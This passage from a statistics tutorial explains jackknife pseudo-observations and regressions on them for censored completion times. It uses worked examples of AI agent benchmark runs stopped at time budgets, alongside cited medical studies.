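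It becomes useful when some of the values are missing but their mean can be estimated another way. Andersen, Klein and Rosthøj (2003), in *Generalised linear models for correlated pseudo-observations, with applications to multi-state models*, recognized that this is true of censored data. They were studying patients who move between several states of health. Analysts usually modelled the rate of each transition separately, which made the probability of being in a given state a complicated function of all the coefficients. (The hazard models for agents in the previous sections have the same drawback.) Andersen and colleagues instead computed pseudo-observations from a standard estimate of the state probability and used them as the outcome in a regression. *Pseudo-observations in a multistate setting* (Overgaard, Andersen and Parner, 2023) describes one of their examples, in which the outcome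 was whether a bone marrow transplant patient had acute graft-versus-host disease at a given time without having relapsed or died.

Sawyer warns against using the jackknife on an estimate that depends on only one or two data points, such as the median. With an even number of distinct completion times, leaving out one run can produce only two different medians, so the pseudo-observations for the median would take only two values. The estimated chance of finishing by a fixed time responds more smoothly to each run.

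### The five runs at eight hours

In the five-run example, three runs finished, at 2, 4 and 7 hours, and the evaluator stopped the other two at 5 and 10 hours. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of finishing within 8 hours was 0.7. Computing the pseudo-observations means repeating that estimate five times, leaving out a different run each time.

If we leave out the run stopped at 5 hours, we know every remaining run's outcome at 8 hours. Three of the four had finished by then, so the estimate is 0.75 and the pseudo-observation is 5 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.75 = 0.5. If we instead leave out the run stopped at 10 hours, only one run is still under observation just before hour 7. When it finishes at hour 7, the estimated share unfinished drops to zero, so the estimate is 1 and the pseudo-observation is 5 × 0.7 − 4 × 1 = −0.5.

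| Run left out | Estimate from the other four | Pseudo-observation |
|---|---|---|
| finished at 2 hours | 0.625 | 1 |
| finished at 4 hours | 0.625 | 1 |
| stopped at 5 hours | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| finished at 7 hours | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| stopped at 10 hours | 1 | −0.5 |

The five pseudo-observations add up to 3.5, so their mean is 0.7, the same as the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

The 0.5 equals the estimated chance that a run unfinished at 5 hours finishes by 8. The estimated share of unfinished runs falls from 0.6 at 5 hours to 0.3 at 8 hours, so half of the runs unfinished at 5 hours finish in between. The pseudo-observation matches this chance exactly because the evaluator had not stopped any run before this one. When the evaluator has stopped other runs earlier, a censored run's value usually differs somewhat from the corresponding chance.

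The value of 1.5 looks odder, since a run can finish at most once. It comes from the reweighting in the Kaplan-Meier estimator, where the two runs still going at hour 5 share the weight of the run that was stopped there. The completion at hour 7 is also evidence that the stopped run might have finished, so it counts for more than 1. The run with the ten-hour budget is evidence that the stopped run might not have finished, so its value is below 0. The runs that finished at 2 and 4 hours get exactly 1 because they ended before any run was stopped and give no evidence about what happens after hour 5.

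Real data show the same pattern, usually with smaller departures from 0 and 1. *Pseudo-values for survival data* (Therneau, 2026) gives the values for 23 leukaemia patients. The first censoring was at 13 months, so every pseudo-observation at 12 months is exactly 0 or 1. For the probability of relapse by 24 months, the values are 0.21 for the patient censored at 13 months, 1.11 for those who relapsed at 18 and 23 months, and −0.03 for those known to be free of relapse at 24 months. In a set of 929 colon cancer patients, the values cluster around 0 and 1, but the highest is 1.4.

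Heavy censoring spreads pseudo-observations out more. Schenk, Berger and Schmid (2024), in *Pseudo-value regression trees*, simulated 1,000 individuals, half of them censored, and found that the distribution of the values depended strongly on the target time and the pattern of censoring, and did not resemble any standard one. A regression on pseudo-observations can therefore rely only on their average, not on the shape of their distribution.

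### A weighted outcome plus a correction

Writing the same numbers another way makes it easier to see why that average is right. *A comparison of Kaplan–Meier-based inverse probability of censoring weighted regression methods* (Overgaard, 2024) starts from inverse probability weighting, a technique for missing data. If only two thirds of the outcomes of some kind are observed, each observed one counts 1.5 times to make up for the missing ones.

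For a run whose outcome at time $t$ is known, the weight $\hat W_i$ is 1 divided by the estimated probability that observation lasts until the run finishes or until $t$, whichever comes first. A run whose outcome is unknown has a weight of 0. The probability comes from a Kaplan-Meier estimate that treats being stopped as the event and finishing as censoring. In the five-run example, three runs were under observation at hour 5 and the evaluator stopped one of them, so the estimated probability of still being observed after hour 5 is 2/3, and the weight is 1.5.

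Overgaard shows that the pseudo-observation is equal to

$$\hat\theta_i=\hat W_iY_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\hat W_j-\hat W_j^{(-i)}\right)Y_j,$$

where $\hat W_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight that run $j$ would have if run $i$ were not in the data. The first term is the run's own weighted outcome. The sum is a correction for the run's influence on the weights of the others.

| Run | Weight | Outcome at 8 hours | Weighted outcome | Correction | Pseudo-observation |
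|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finished at 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| finished at 4 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| stopped at 5 hours | 0 | unknown | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| finished at 7 hours | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| stopped at 10 hours | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the run stopped at 5 hours, no outcome would be missing, and the run that finished at 7 hours would have a weight of 1 instead of 1.5. The correction is the difference, 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Without the run stopped at 10 hours, only the run that finished at 7 hours would be left to represent the missing outcome, so its weight would be 2 and the correction is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

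The weighted outcome has the right average for runs with any given features. Suppose a group of runs would all finish at hour 7, and two thirds have a budget long enough for the evaluator to see them finish. Those runs contribute 1.5 each and the rest contribute 0, so the average is 1, the true outcome. This works for every completion time, and so for any mix of completion times that a model feature might produce. It requires that the chance of being observed not depend on the features or on how the run would have gone. The correction averages to zero among runs with the same features, at least in large samples, so adding it leaves the average unchanged.

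### The average given the features

In symbols, if $X_i$ stands for the features of run $i$, such as model size or reasoning mode, the property that makes the method work is

$$E(\hat\theta_i\mid X_i)\approx E(Y_i(t)\mid X_i)=P(T_i\le t\mid X_i).$$

The left side is the average pseudo-observation among runs with the same features, and the right side is the chance that such a run finishes by time $t$. An individual pseudo-observation doesn't need to be a probability, just as a run with a 60% chance of finishing has an outcome of 1 or 0. A regression recovers the 60% by averaging, which also works with values of 1.25 and −0.25.

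An invented example with 600 runs illustrates the averaging. Half of the runs use a reasoning mode. No run finishes in the first five hours, but by eight hours 80% of runs with the mode on would finish, compared with 20% of those with it off. Within each group, the evaluator randomly assigns a five-hour budget to 100 runs and a ten-hour budget to the other 200. The overall chance of finishing by eight hours is 0.5, and the leave-one-out calculation gives the values below, rounded to two decimal places.

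| Runs | Pseudo-observation | Number with mode on | Number with mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped at 5 hours | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| finished by 8 hours | 1.25 | 160 | 40 |
| known to be unfinished at 8 hours | −0.25 | 40 | 160 |
| Average pseudo-observation | | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The averages match the true chances, even though the calculation of the pseudo-observations didn't use the reasoning mode. All the stopped runs have the same value, 0.5, which is too low for runs with the mode on and too high for the others. The values above 1 and below 0 compensate for this. With the mode on, more of the observed runs have the value 1.25, which raises the group's average by just enough.

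Keeping the known outcomes as 1 and 0 and putting in 0.5 only where the outcome is missing would shrink the estimated effect of the reasoning mode from 60 percentage points to 40. The overall average would still be right, at 0.5, but the average would be (100 × 0.5 + 160) / 300 = 0.70 with the mode on and 0.30 with it off. Trimming the pseudo-observations to lie between 0 and 1 would shrink the estimate in the same way, so an analyst should leave values outside that range as they are.

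Weighted outcomes without the correction would also average 0.80 and 0.20, because each finished run would count 1.5 and every other run 0. Under Overgaard's variance formulas, the correction lowers the standard error of the difference between the two modes from about 0.049 to about 0.040. Without it, a run with an unknown outcome counts 0, the same as a run known to be unfinished, so the estimate depends more on how many short budgets each group happened to draw.

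Overgaard also examined a third method, which weights a run's whole contribution to the regression, dropping the runs with unknown outcomes and giving more weight to the rest. He found no clear winner among the three, because the ranking depends on when censoring happens. Weighting the whole contribution does well when most censoring comes early, and weighting only the outcome does well when most comes shortly before $t$. To him, pseudo-observations seemed to have the best chance of a low variance overall, though he called the reasons rather vague.

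### Large-sample theory

Graw, Gerds and Schumacher (2009) pointed out in *On pseudo-values for regression analysis in competing risks models* that the founding paper's proof was incomplete, because it established only the overall average of the pseudo-observations. That justifies the regression only if the features have no effect. Substituting 0.5 for unknown outcomes shows why, since it also gets the overall average right but gets the effect of the reasoning mode wrong.

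Graw and colleagues closed the gap with an expansion that works for estimators much as a Taylor series works for functions. They showed that

$$\hat\theta_i=\theta+\dot\psi(O_i)+\text{remainder},$$

where $\theta$ is the true overall probability and $O_i$ is the record of run $i$, meaning its time and how observation ended. The influence function $\dot\psi$ describes how the estimate responds to a little more data like that record. The remainder shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. Among runs with features $x$, the average influence is the difference between the chance of the event for such runs and the overall chance $\theta$. Adding $\theta$ back gives the chance for runs with those features.

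The proof assumes that a run's cutoff time is independent of its completion time, kind of ending and features, and that there is some chance of observing runs beyond $t$. If these conditions hold and the regression model has the right form, the estimated coefficients approach the true ones as the data grow, and the estimation errors are approximately normally distributed.

Graw and colleagues also concluded that the usual standard errors would be correct in large samples, but Jacobsen and Martinussen (2016), in *A Note on the Large Sample Properties of Estimators*, showed that they are typically too large. In many applications the difference is minor. The usual standard errors come from the sandwich variance, which estimates the uncertainty of regression coefficients from the scatter of the outcomes around the fitted values. Here it treats the pseudo-observations as independent, which is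 not quite true because each one depends on an estimate that uses all the runs. Jacobsen and Martinussen found that this dependence adds a term to the regression's errors that does not vanish, however large the sample.

In the 600-run example, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.044 for the effect of the reasoning mode, but the correct figure is 0.040. This overestimate makes confidence intervals slightly too wide. Overgaard, Andersen and Parner report that in some simulations the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value more than 96% or 97% of the time, but they considered those scenarios rather extreme. The problem is worst when features have strong effects and many runs are censored. The R package eventglm provides the corrected formula, according to *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes*.

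Overgaard, Parner and Pedersen (2017) give the most general results in *Asymptotic theory of generalized estimating equations based on jack-knife pseudo-observations*. Their theory covers estimators that respond smoothly enough to small changes in the data, which they showed include the Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen estimators. It therefore applies to the chance of finishing, the chance of finishing correctly and the average time used, under the same strict form of independent censoring.

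### Correct completions and time used

The formula stays the same for other outcomes, and only the estimate $\hat\theta$ changes. For correct completion by time $t$ one uses the Aalen-Johansen estimate:

$$\hat\theta_i=n\hat F_1(t)-(n-1)\hat F_1^{(-i)}(t).$$

In the version of the five-run example where the run ending at hour 4 had submitted a wrong answer, $\hat F_1(8)$ was 0.5. Without that run the estimate is 0.625, so the run's pseudo-observation is 5 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.625 = 0, its known outcome. The other four pseudo-observations are the same as before.

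Graw and colleagues used this version on 442 patients with new hip prostheses. The event was an operation to replace a loose prosthesis, and death was the competing event. Neither had happened to 246 patients by the time observation ended. The researchers calculated pseudo-observations for every patient at 100-day intervals, which let them follow how the effect of prosthesis type changed over time.

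An evaluator may also want to know how long runs take. The average completion time is hard to estimate when the longest runs are cut off, and for agents it may be infinite. The restricted mean time avoids both problems by counting only the time a run uses up to $t$. Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen (2022), in *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values*, define it as the area under the survival curve:

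$$\mu(t)=E\{\min(T,t)\}=\int_0^t S(u)\,du.$$

For the five runs, the Kaplan-Meier curve is 1 for the first two hours, 0.8 for the next two, 0.6 for the next three and 0.3 for the last. The area under it up to hour 8 is 2 + 1.6 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 5.7 hours. Each run's pseudo-observation is again $n$ times the full estimate minus $n-1$ times the estimate without that run. The table shows the three outcomes side by side, where the run ending at hour 4 is the wrong answer.

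| Run | Finished by 8 hours | Correct by 8 hours | Hours used, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct answer at 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| wrong answer at 4 hours | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| stopped at 5 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| correct answer at 7 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| stopped at 10 hours | −0.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.7 |

The run stopped at 5 hours gets 7.5. This is the sum of the five hours it had already used, the two hours up to hour 7, during which no run in the data finished, and an expected half hour after that, because half of the runs still going finished at hour 7. The value could hardly have been below 5. For the unrestricted mean, *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) proves that a censored case's pseudo-observation is never smaller than its censoring time. The last run's 8.5, which exceeds the eight hours available, arises for the same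 reason as the −0.5.

Coefficients in a regression on these values are in units of time, so they are easy to interpret. In Therneau's analysis of lung cancer patients over two and a half years, each additional point on a scale of how much the illness limits daily activity was associated with a loss of about 0.26 years, after adjusting for sex and age.

For agents, a lower average time used is not necessarily better, because quick wrong answers also lower it. Overgaard lists an outcome that is more informative here, the time from an event of one kind to the target time. In medicine this is the time lost to a particular cause of death. For agents it would be the part of the eight hours during which a correct answer is already available. In the example it averages 1.5 hours per run, which is the area under $\hat F_1$ up to hour 8.

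### The infinitesimal jackknife

The leave-one-out calculation needs a new estimate for every run, and each of these uses nearly all the data. Doubling the number of runs therefore roughly quadruples the work if the software repeats the whole calculation each time. The infinitesimal jackknife avoids the repetition. Instead of removing a run, one gives every run a weight, $w_i=1$ to begin with, and calculates how fast the estimate changes as the weight of run $i$ changes:

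$$\hat\theta_i^{\,IJ}=\hat\theta+n\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_i}.$$

This derivative has an explicit formula, so a single pass through the full data is enough. Therneau relays a geometric description from the statistician Bradley Efron, in which the estimate is a surface above the space of possible weights. The infinitesimal jackknife uses the plane that touches the surface at the actual data, while the ordinary jackknife uses a plane that cuts through it at nearby points.

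For the five runs, the shortcut gives 1, 1, 0.5, 1.25 and −0.25. The mean is still 0.7, but the two most extreme values are closer to 0 and 1. The shortcut and leave-one-out values differ here because removing one run out of five is a large change. In the 600-run example they are almost equal, with a finished run getting 1.2506 from leave-one-out and 1.25 from the shortcut. *Regression models for censored time-to-event data using infinitesimal jack-knife pseudo-observations* (Parner, Andersen and Overgaard, 2023) proves that for the Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen estimators the difference becomes negligible in large samples, so regressions on either kind of value have the same large-sample properties.

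The derivatives are also useful for checking a calculation. Therneau notes that the sum of their squares is exactly Greenwood's variance for the Kaplan-Meier estimate. For the five runs, the derivatives are 0.06, 0.06, −0.04, 0.11 and −0.19. Their squares add up to 0.057, and the square root of that sum is the standard error of 0.24 given earlier.

The shortcut matters more for larger datasets. Bouaziz (2021), in *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring*, derived similar formulas and sees their main use in machine learning, where samples often run into the millions. A benchmark with about a thousand runs, like METR's, needs only about a thousand short calculations, which a computer can do without the shortcut. The shortcut would save substantial computing time on the 278,700 responses in the CRATER study.

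Bootstrapping makes the shortcut more useful, even for moderate samples. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the data and repeats the whole analysis on each to see how much the coefficients vary. With 1,000 bootstrap samples of 2,912 runs each, the size of OWE-Bench, the ordinary jackknife would need about 2.9 million estimates, while the shortcut needs one pass per sample. Parner and colleagues recommend combining the shortcut with the bootstrap because this avoids the bias in the usual standard errors.

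The computation is often even simpler for agent evaluations, because they use only a few different budgets. Overgaard, Andersen and Parner point out that people with the same kinds of events in the same intervals between censoring times have identical pseudo-observations for a given target time. If every run has a budget of five or ten hours and nothing else interrupts it, there are only four possible values at eight hours, one each for runs that finished within five hours, runs stopped at five hours, runs that finished between five and eight hours, and runs still going at eight. The exact jackknife then needs only four leave-one-out estimates, however many runs there are.

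## Regressing pseudo-observations on model features

Once every run has a pseudo-observation, an evaluator can use ordinary regression to relate the chance of finishing to features such as model size. In the invented example used throughout, an evaluator tests a small and a large model, each with its reasoning mode off and on, and runs each of the four configurations 100 times. Half of each configuration's runs, chosen at random, get a 4-hour budget, and the other half get 8 hours. No agent submits a wrong answer, so every run that ends on its own is a correct completion.

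| Configuration | Finished by 4 hours, out of 100 | Still going at 4 hours with an 8-hour budget | Of these, finished by 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reasoning off | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| Small, reasoning on | 10 | 45 | 18 |
| Large, reasoning off | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Large, reasoning on | 30 | 35 | 21 |

Each budget accounted for half of the runs that finished by hour 4. The evaluator stopped another 150 runs at hour 4, so their outcomes at hour 8 are unknown.

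A benchmark would normally score each run at its own budget. The small model then finishes 28 of 100 runs with reasoning off and 28 with it on, and the large model finishes 52 and 51. On these scores the reasoning mode makes almost no difference.

### The model and its estimating equation

Let $p_i$ be the chance that a run with the features of run $i$ finishes by the target time. The regression model is

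$$g(p_i)=X_i^{\top}\beta=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{large}_i+\beta_2\,\text{reasoning}_i,$$

where each feature is 1 if the run has it and 0 if not. The link function $g$ determines the scale on which the effects of the features add up. The simplest choice is the identity link, $g(p)=p$, which makes $\beta_2$ the number of percentage points (divided by 100) that the reasoning mode adds to the chance of finishing.

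To estimate the coefficients, one solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial\beta}\,\frac{1}{v_i}\,(\hat\theta_i-p_i)=0,$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the pseudo-observation. The working variance $v_i$ is the analyst's guess at how widely outcomes scatter around $p_i$. A poor guess costs some precision but does not bias the coefficients. With the identity link and $v_i=1$, the equation becomes $\sum_i X_i(\hat\theta_i-X_i^{\top}\beta)=0$, which is ordinary least squares, as *Pseudo-value Based Mean Cumulative Count Regression* (2026) points out for a related outcome. The fitted chances for the runs with reasoning on then have the same average as their pseudo-observations, and likewise for the runs of the large model.

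Standard logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, has difficulty with pseudo-observations below 0 or above 1. Therneau explains that it does not accept outcomes outside this range and that it assumes the variance falls to zero as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. An analyst can still use the logit link with a constant variance $v_i$. The founding paper on pseudo-observations suggested that $v_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ might give more precise estimates. Sachs and Gabriel (2022), in *Event History Regression with Pseudo-Observations*, report that this choice makes the calculation much less stable, and their software keeps the variance constant.

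### The 400 runs at 4 and 8 hours

By 4 hours, 100 of the 400 runs had finished, leaving a share of 0.75 unfinished. The evaluator followed 150 of the unfinished runs to 8 hours, and 59 of them finished. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share unfinished at 8 hours is therefore 0.75 × 91/150 = 0.455, and the estimated chance of finishing by then is 0.545. Leaving out one run at a time gives each run a pseudo-observation, and these take four distinct values.

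| Kind of run | Number | Pseudo-observation at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finished by 4 hours | 100 | 1 |
| Stopped at 4 hours | 150 | 0.393 |
| Finished between 4 and 8 hours | 59 | 1.611 |
| Unfinished at 8 hours | 91 | −0.396 |

The small model with reasoning off has 20, 40, 8 and 32 runs of these kinds, so its average is (20 × 1 + 40 × 0.393 + 8 × 1.611 − 32 × 0.396)/100 = 0.36. At 4 hours every outcome is known, so each pseudo-observation is either 1 or 0.

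| Configuration | Chance by 4 hours | Chance by 8 hours | Scored at own budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, reasoning off | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Small, reasoning on | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Large, reasoning off | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Large, reasoning on | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Effect of reasoning | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.005 |
| Effect of model size | +0.20 | +0.27 | +0.235 |

The two bottom rows are coefficients from least-squares regressions with an identity link. The reasoning mode lowers the chance of finishing within 4 hours by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of finishing within 8 hours by about 9. Scoring each run at its own budget averages the loss at 4 hours with the gain at 8, so the two almost cancel.

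The gain at 8 hours is also less certain than the loss at 4 hours. Its standard error is 0.064, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.22 and includes zero. The interval for the effect at 4 hours runs from −0.18 to −0.02.

In this example, an evaluator could have ignored the 4-hour runs. Simple proportions from the 200 runs with 8-hour budgets give the same four chances, because the early completions happened to split evenly. Adding the 4-hour runs lowers the standard error of the reasoning effect from about 0.067 to 0.063 (by the exact variance formula below), a small improvement for 200 extra runs. The 4-hour runs contribute a lot to the estimate at 4 hours but contain no information about what happens afterwards.

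### What a coefficient means under each link

With links other than the identity, exponentiating the coefficient gives a ratio. The last two columns of the table compare reasoning on with reasoning off at 8 hours.

| Link | $g(p)$ | Meaning | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $p$ | $\beta$ is a difference in chances | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Log | $\log p$ | $e^{\beta}$ is a ratio of chances | 1.28 | 1.13 |
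| Logit | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $e^{\beta}$ is an odds ratio | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| Complementary log-log | $\log\{-\log(1-p)\}$ | $e^{\beta}$ is a ratio of cumulative hazards | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The odds are the chance of finishing, $p$, divided by the chance of not finishing. The cumulative hazard, $-\log(1-p)$, adds up the rate of finishing among runs still in progress from the start to the target time.

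A model with a single reasoning coefficient assumes that reasoning has the same effect for both model sizes on the chosen scale. Here the effect isn't exactly equal on any of the scales, and 400 runs are far too few to show which scale comes closest. An analyst can avoid this assumption by adding an interaction, which gives each model size its own reasoning effect. Every link then produces the same four chances, one for each model size with and without reasoning.

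Differences in chances are the easiest to act on. Ambrogi, Biganzoli and Boracchi (2014), in *Model-based estimation of measures of association for time-to-event outcomes*, recommend also reporting their inverse, which in medicine is the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. For the reasoning mode, this inverse is 1/0.09 at 8 hours, so an evaluator would have to switch the mode on for about 11 runs to get one more completion by then. At 4 hours, switching it on for ten runs results in one fewer completion.

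The identity and log links also have an advantage that Sachs and Gabriel call collapsibility. Leaving out a feature unrelated to the reasoning mode doesn't change the mode's true coefficient under these two links, but usually does under the others. In the example, averaging over the two model sizes gives a chance of 0.50 with reasoning off and 0.59 with it on. The difference of 0.09 lies between the differences for the two sizes, but the odds ratio of 1.44 is smaller than the odds ratio for either size. Leaving out task difficulty would have the same effect, so two evaluations of the same mode could report different odds ratios just because one adjusted for difficulty.

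These two links can produce fitted chances outside the range from 0 to 1, however, and the log link can be hard to fit. When Overgaard used the log link on simulated samples with five yes-or-no features, the calculation failed to converge in about 9% of samples with 64 cases but almost always converged with 192. Results with the log link also depend on whether the outcome is finishing or not finishing. For the small model, reasoning multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.28 and the chance of being unfinished by 0.84, which are not inverses of each other. With the identity or logit link, switching the outcome only reverses the sign of the coefficient.

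### Fitting several target times together

An evaluator will often care about more than one target time. They can then give each run one row of data for each target time $t_k$ and fit

$$g\{p_i(t_k)\}=\alpha_k+X_i^{\top}\beta_k.$$

Each time has its own intercept $\alpha_k$, because more runs have finished by later times. The effects $\beta_k$ can vary over time or stay constant.

The rows of one run are correlated, since a run that has finished by hour 4 has also finished by hour 8. Generalized estimating equations (GEE) extend the earlier equation to such data by using a working correlation matrix, which is a guess at how the rows of a run are related, alongside the working variance. Orsini, Brard and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian generalized method of moments applied to pseudo-observations in survival analysis* that the coefficients approach the right values even if this guess is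 wrong, and that analysts of pseudo-observations usually treat the rows as independent at this stage.

The correlation still has to enter the standard errors, and it does so through the sandwich variance:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta)=A^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i}u_iu_i^{\top}\Big)A^{-1}.$$

Here $u_i$ is run $i$'s contribution to the left side of the estimating equation, summed over its rows, and $A$ measures how steeply that left side changes with $\beta$. Summing before multiplying accounts for any correlation between the rows of a run.

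In the example, the estimated reasoning effects are −0.10 at 4 hours and 0.09 at 8 hours. The change is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.062 and a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.31. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the mode's effect is higher at 8 hours than at 4, although the effect at 8 hours alone might be zero. Treating the 800 rows as 800 separate runs would have given a standard error of 0.076 for the change.

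If the model instead has a single reasoning effect for both times, the estimate is −0.005 because it averages two effects of opposite sign. Scoring runs at their own budgets makes the same mistake. The standard error is 0.044, and ignoring the correlation would understate it as 0.038. A shared effect is reasonable only if separate estimates at the different times are similar.

Effects can also change gradually in real data. Sachs and Gabriel analysed deaths among 929 colon cancer patients, some of whom received a combination of two drugs. The drugs lowered the chance of having died by 2 percentage points at 500 days, 7 at 1,000 days and 13 at 2,500 days. Estimating a single effect for all three times gave 7 points, which describes only the effect at 1,000 days well.

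Adding more target times adds little information about a constant effect. Therneau used the same patients to study relapse or death, with target times one to six years after the start. The estimated effect of the drug combination was −0.160 with year 4 alone, −0.140 with three target times and −0.135 with all six. Each estimate was about four standard errors from zero. According to Orsini and colleagues, five target times spaced evenly over the event times are enough in practice to capture the whole Kaplan-Meier curve. For agents, the times at which a user would need the result are a more natural choice.

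### Why the standard errors tend to be too large

The sandwich variance ignores the dependence between pseudo-observations, and Overgaard's variance formulas show how much this matters. If a coin toss decides each run's budget, the large-sample variance of the reasoning effect at 8 hours satisfies

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_2)\approx 0.91+0.75\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi\mid T>4).$$

The variance would be 0.91 if the evaluator had followed every run for 8 hours. The other term is the variance added by stopping half of the runs at 4 hours, when a share of 0.75 was still going. $\phi$ is $2(Y-0.393)$ for a run with reasoning on and $-2(Y-0.393)$ for a run with reasoning off, where $Y$ is 1 if the run finishes by 8 hours and 0.393 is the average of $Y$ among all runs still going at hour 4.

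The sandwich variance uses the mean of $\phi^2$ where the correct formula uses the variance of $\phi$. The mean of $\phi^2$ exceeds the variance of $\phi$ by the square of $\phi$'s mean, so the sandwich variance is never too small in this respect. The two agree only if $\phi$ averages zero, which here would require the reasoning mode to make no difference after hour 4. Of the runs followed past hour 4, 49% of those with the mode on finished by hour 8, compared with 29% of those with it off, so the mean of $\phi$ is 0.20. Its mean square is 0.954 and its variance is 0.914, which makes the sandwich standard error 0.064 and the correct one 0.063.

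The error was also small in Overgaard's simulations. When half of 800 cases were censored early, the average sandwich variance was about 4% too large, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 95.7% of the time. Bouaziz says it is customary to use the sandwich variance anyway. Overgaard cautions that the corrected formula can have its own problems in small samples. A more serious problem for agent evaluations is that several runs share a task, which can make the standard errors much too small.

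### Comparison with hazard models

Most medical papers on censored times use Cox regression instead. It models the hazard of finishing as

$$\lambda(t\mid X)=\lambda_0(t)\,e^{X^{\top}\beta}.$$

The baseline hazard $\lambda_0(t)$ can have any shape, but the hazard ratio $e^{\beta}$ has to be constant over time, which it is not in the example. The reasoning mode multiplies the hazard accumulated in the first 4 hours by 0.47 for the small model and 0.70 for the large one, and the hazard accumulated in the next 4 hours by 2.3 and 1.8. Fitting a grouped-time version of the Cox model to these two periods gives a single hazard ratio of about 0.95. For the small model, the fitted model predicts a chance of finishing by 8 hours of 0.40 with reasoning off and 0.39 with it on, whereas the data give 0.36 and 0.46.

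Medical treatments can also have delayed effects. Orsini, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Bayesian analysis of restricted mean survival time adjusted for covariates using pseudo-observations* that researchers have often seen them when comparing immunotherapy with chemotherapy, and that delayed effects make a hazard ratio hard to interpret.

The complementary log-log link can reveal the problem. If hazard ratios are constant, then

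$$\log\{-\log(1-p_i(t))\}=\log\Lambda_0(t)+X_i^{\top}\beta,$$

where $\Lambda_0(t)$ is the cumulative baseline hazard. A regression on pseudo-observations with this link therefore estimates the same $\beta$ as Cox regression, whatever the target time. For the small model, $e^{\beta}$ is 0.47 at 4 hours and 1.38 at 8 hours, so the hazard ratio cannot be constant.

An analyst can repair the Cox model by allowing a different hazard ratio after hour 4, but only if they know that the ratio changes then. Discrete-time hazard models, which Bogdanov and colleagues used for their waiting game, must also allow the effect of reasoning to change over time. With two 4-hour periods, the runs give 400 + 150 = 550 rows of data. If every configuration has its own hazard in each period, the small model with reasoning off has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.2) = 0.36. This matches the regression on pseudo-observations,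 as do the other three chances. A model with one reasoning effect for both periods would miss the reversal, as the Cox model does.

Hazard models can give the right answer, but the analyst has to model the whole path up to the target time and then convert the result. Ambrogi, Biganzoli and Boracchi describe the usual conversion. The analyst predicts each case's chance twice, once with the feature switched on and once with it off, averages each set of predictions, takes the difference, and bootstraps the whole procedure to get a confidence interval. Regressing pseudo-observations gives the difference and its interval directly, without assuming anything about how the effect developed before the target time.

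Hazard models are more precise than pseudo-observation regression when their assumptions hold. Therneau compared pseudo-observations with the Fine-Gray model, a relative of Cox regression for competing events, on patients at risk of a blood cancer. The coefficients were very close, but the standard errors from pseudo-observations at 30 target times were 20% to 30% larger. Hazard models can also include features that change during a run, such as the number of failed tests so far, which Therneau notes is not possible with pseudo-observations. Cox regression also allows cutoff times to depend on features in the model, while the basic pseudo-observation method does not. This limitation doesn't matter here because budgets are assigned at random.

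### Comparison with weighted regressions

The two regressions based on inverse probability weighting have the same target as pseudo-observations, and Overgaard writes all three in a common form:

$$\sum_i a_i\hat W_i(Y_i-p_i)=0,\qquad \sum_i a_i(\hat W_iY_i-p_i)=0,\qquad \sum_i a_i(\hat\theta_i-p_i)=0.$$

The factor $a_i$ stands for $\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial\beta}\frac{1}{v_i}$ from the earlier equation. The left equation weights a run's whole contribution, the middle one weights only its outcome, and the right one uses pseudo-observations. In the example, runs that finished by hour 4 have a weight of 1, runs stopped at hour 4 have 0, and runs followed beyond hour 4 have 2, because half of the runs still going then were stopped. For the small model with reasoning off, the left equation gives (20 + 2 × 8)/(20 + 2 × 40) and the middle one gives (20 + 2 × 8)/100, both of which equal 0.36.

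The estimates agree so closely because the budgets split each configuration evenly, but their precision differs. For budgets assigned by coin toss, Overgaard's formulas give the reasoning effect a standard error of about 0.064 with weighting of the whole contribution, 0.071 with weighting of the outcome, and 0.063 with pseudo-observations.

Overgaard's finding that no method always has the lowest variance holds even in a simple setting. He simulated two groups whose chances of an event by the target time were 1/6 and 1/2, and estimated the difference 10,000 times for each pattern of censoring. The table shows the variance of the estimates, multiplied by the sample size of 800.

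| Censoring | Weighting the whole contribution | Weighting the outcome | Pseudo-observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cases, 20% of the way to the target time | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Half the cases, 80% of the way | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| At a constant rate | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.46 |

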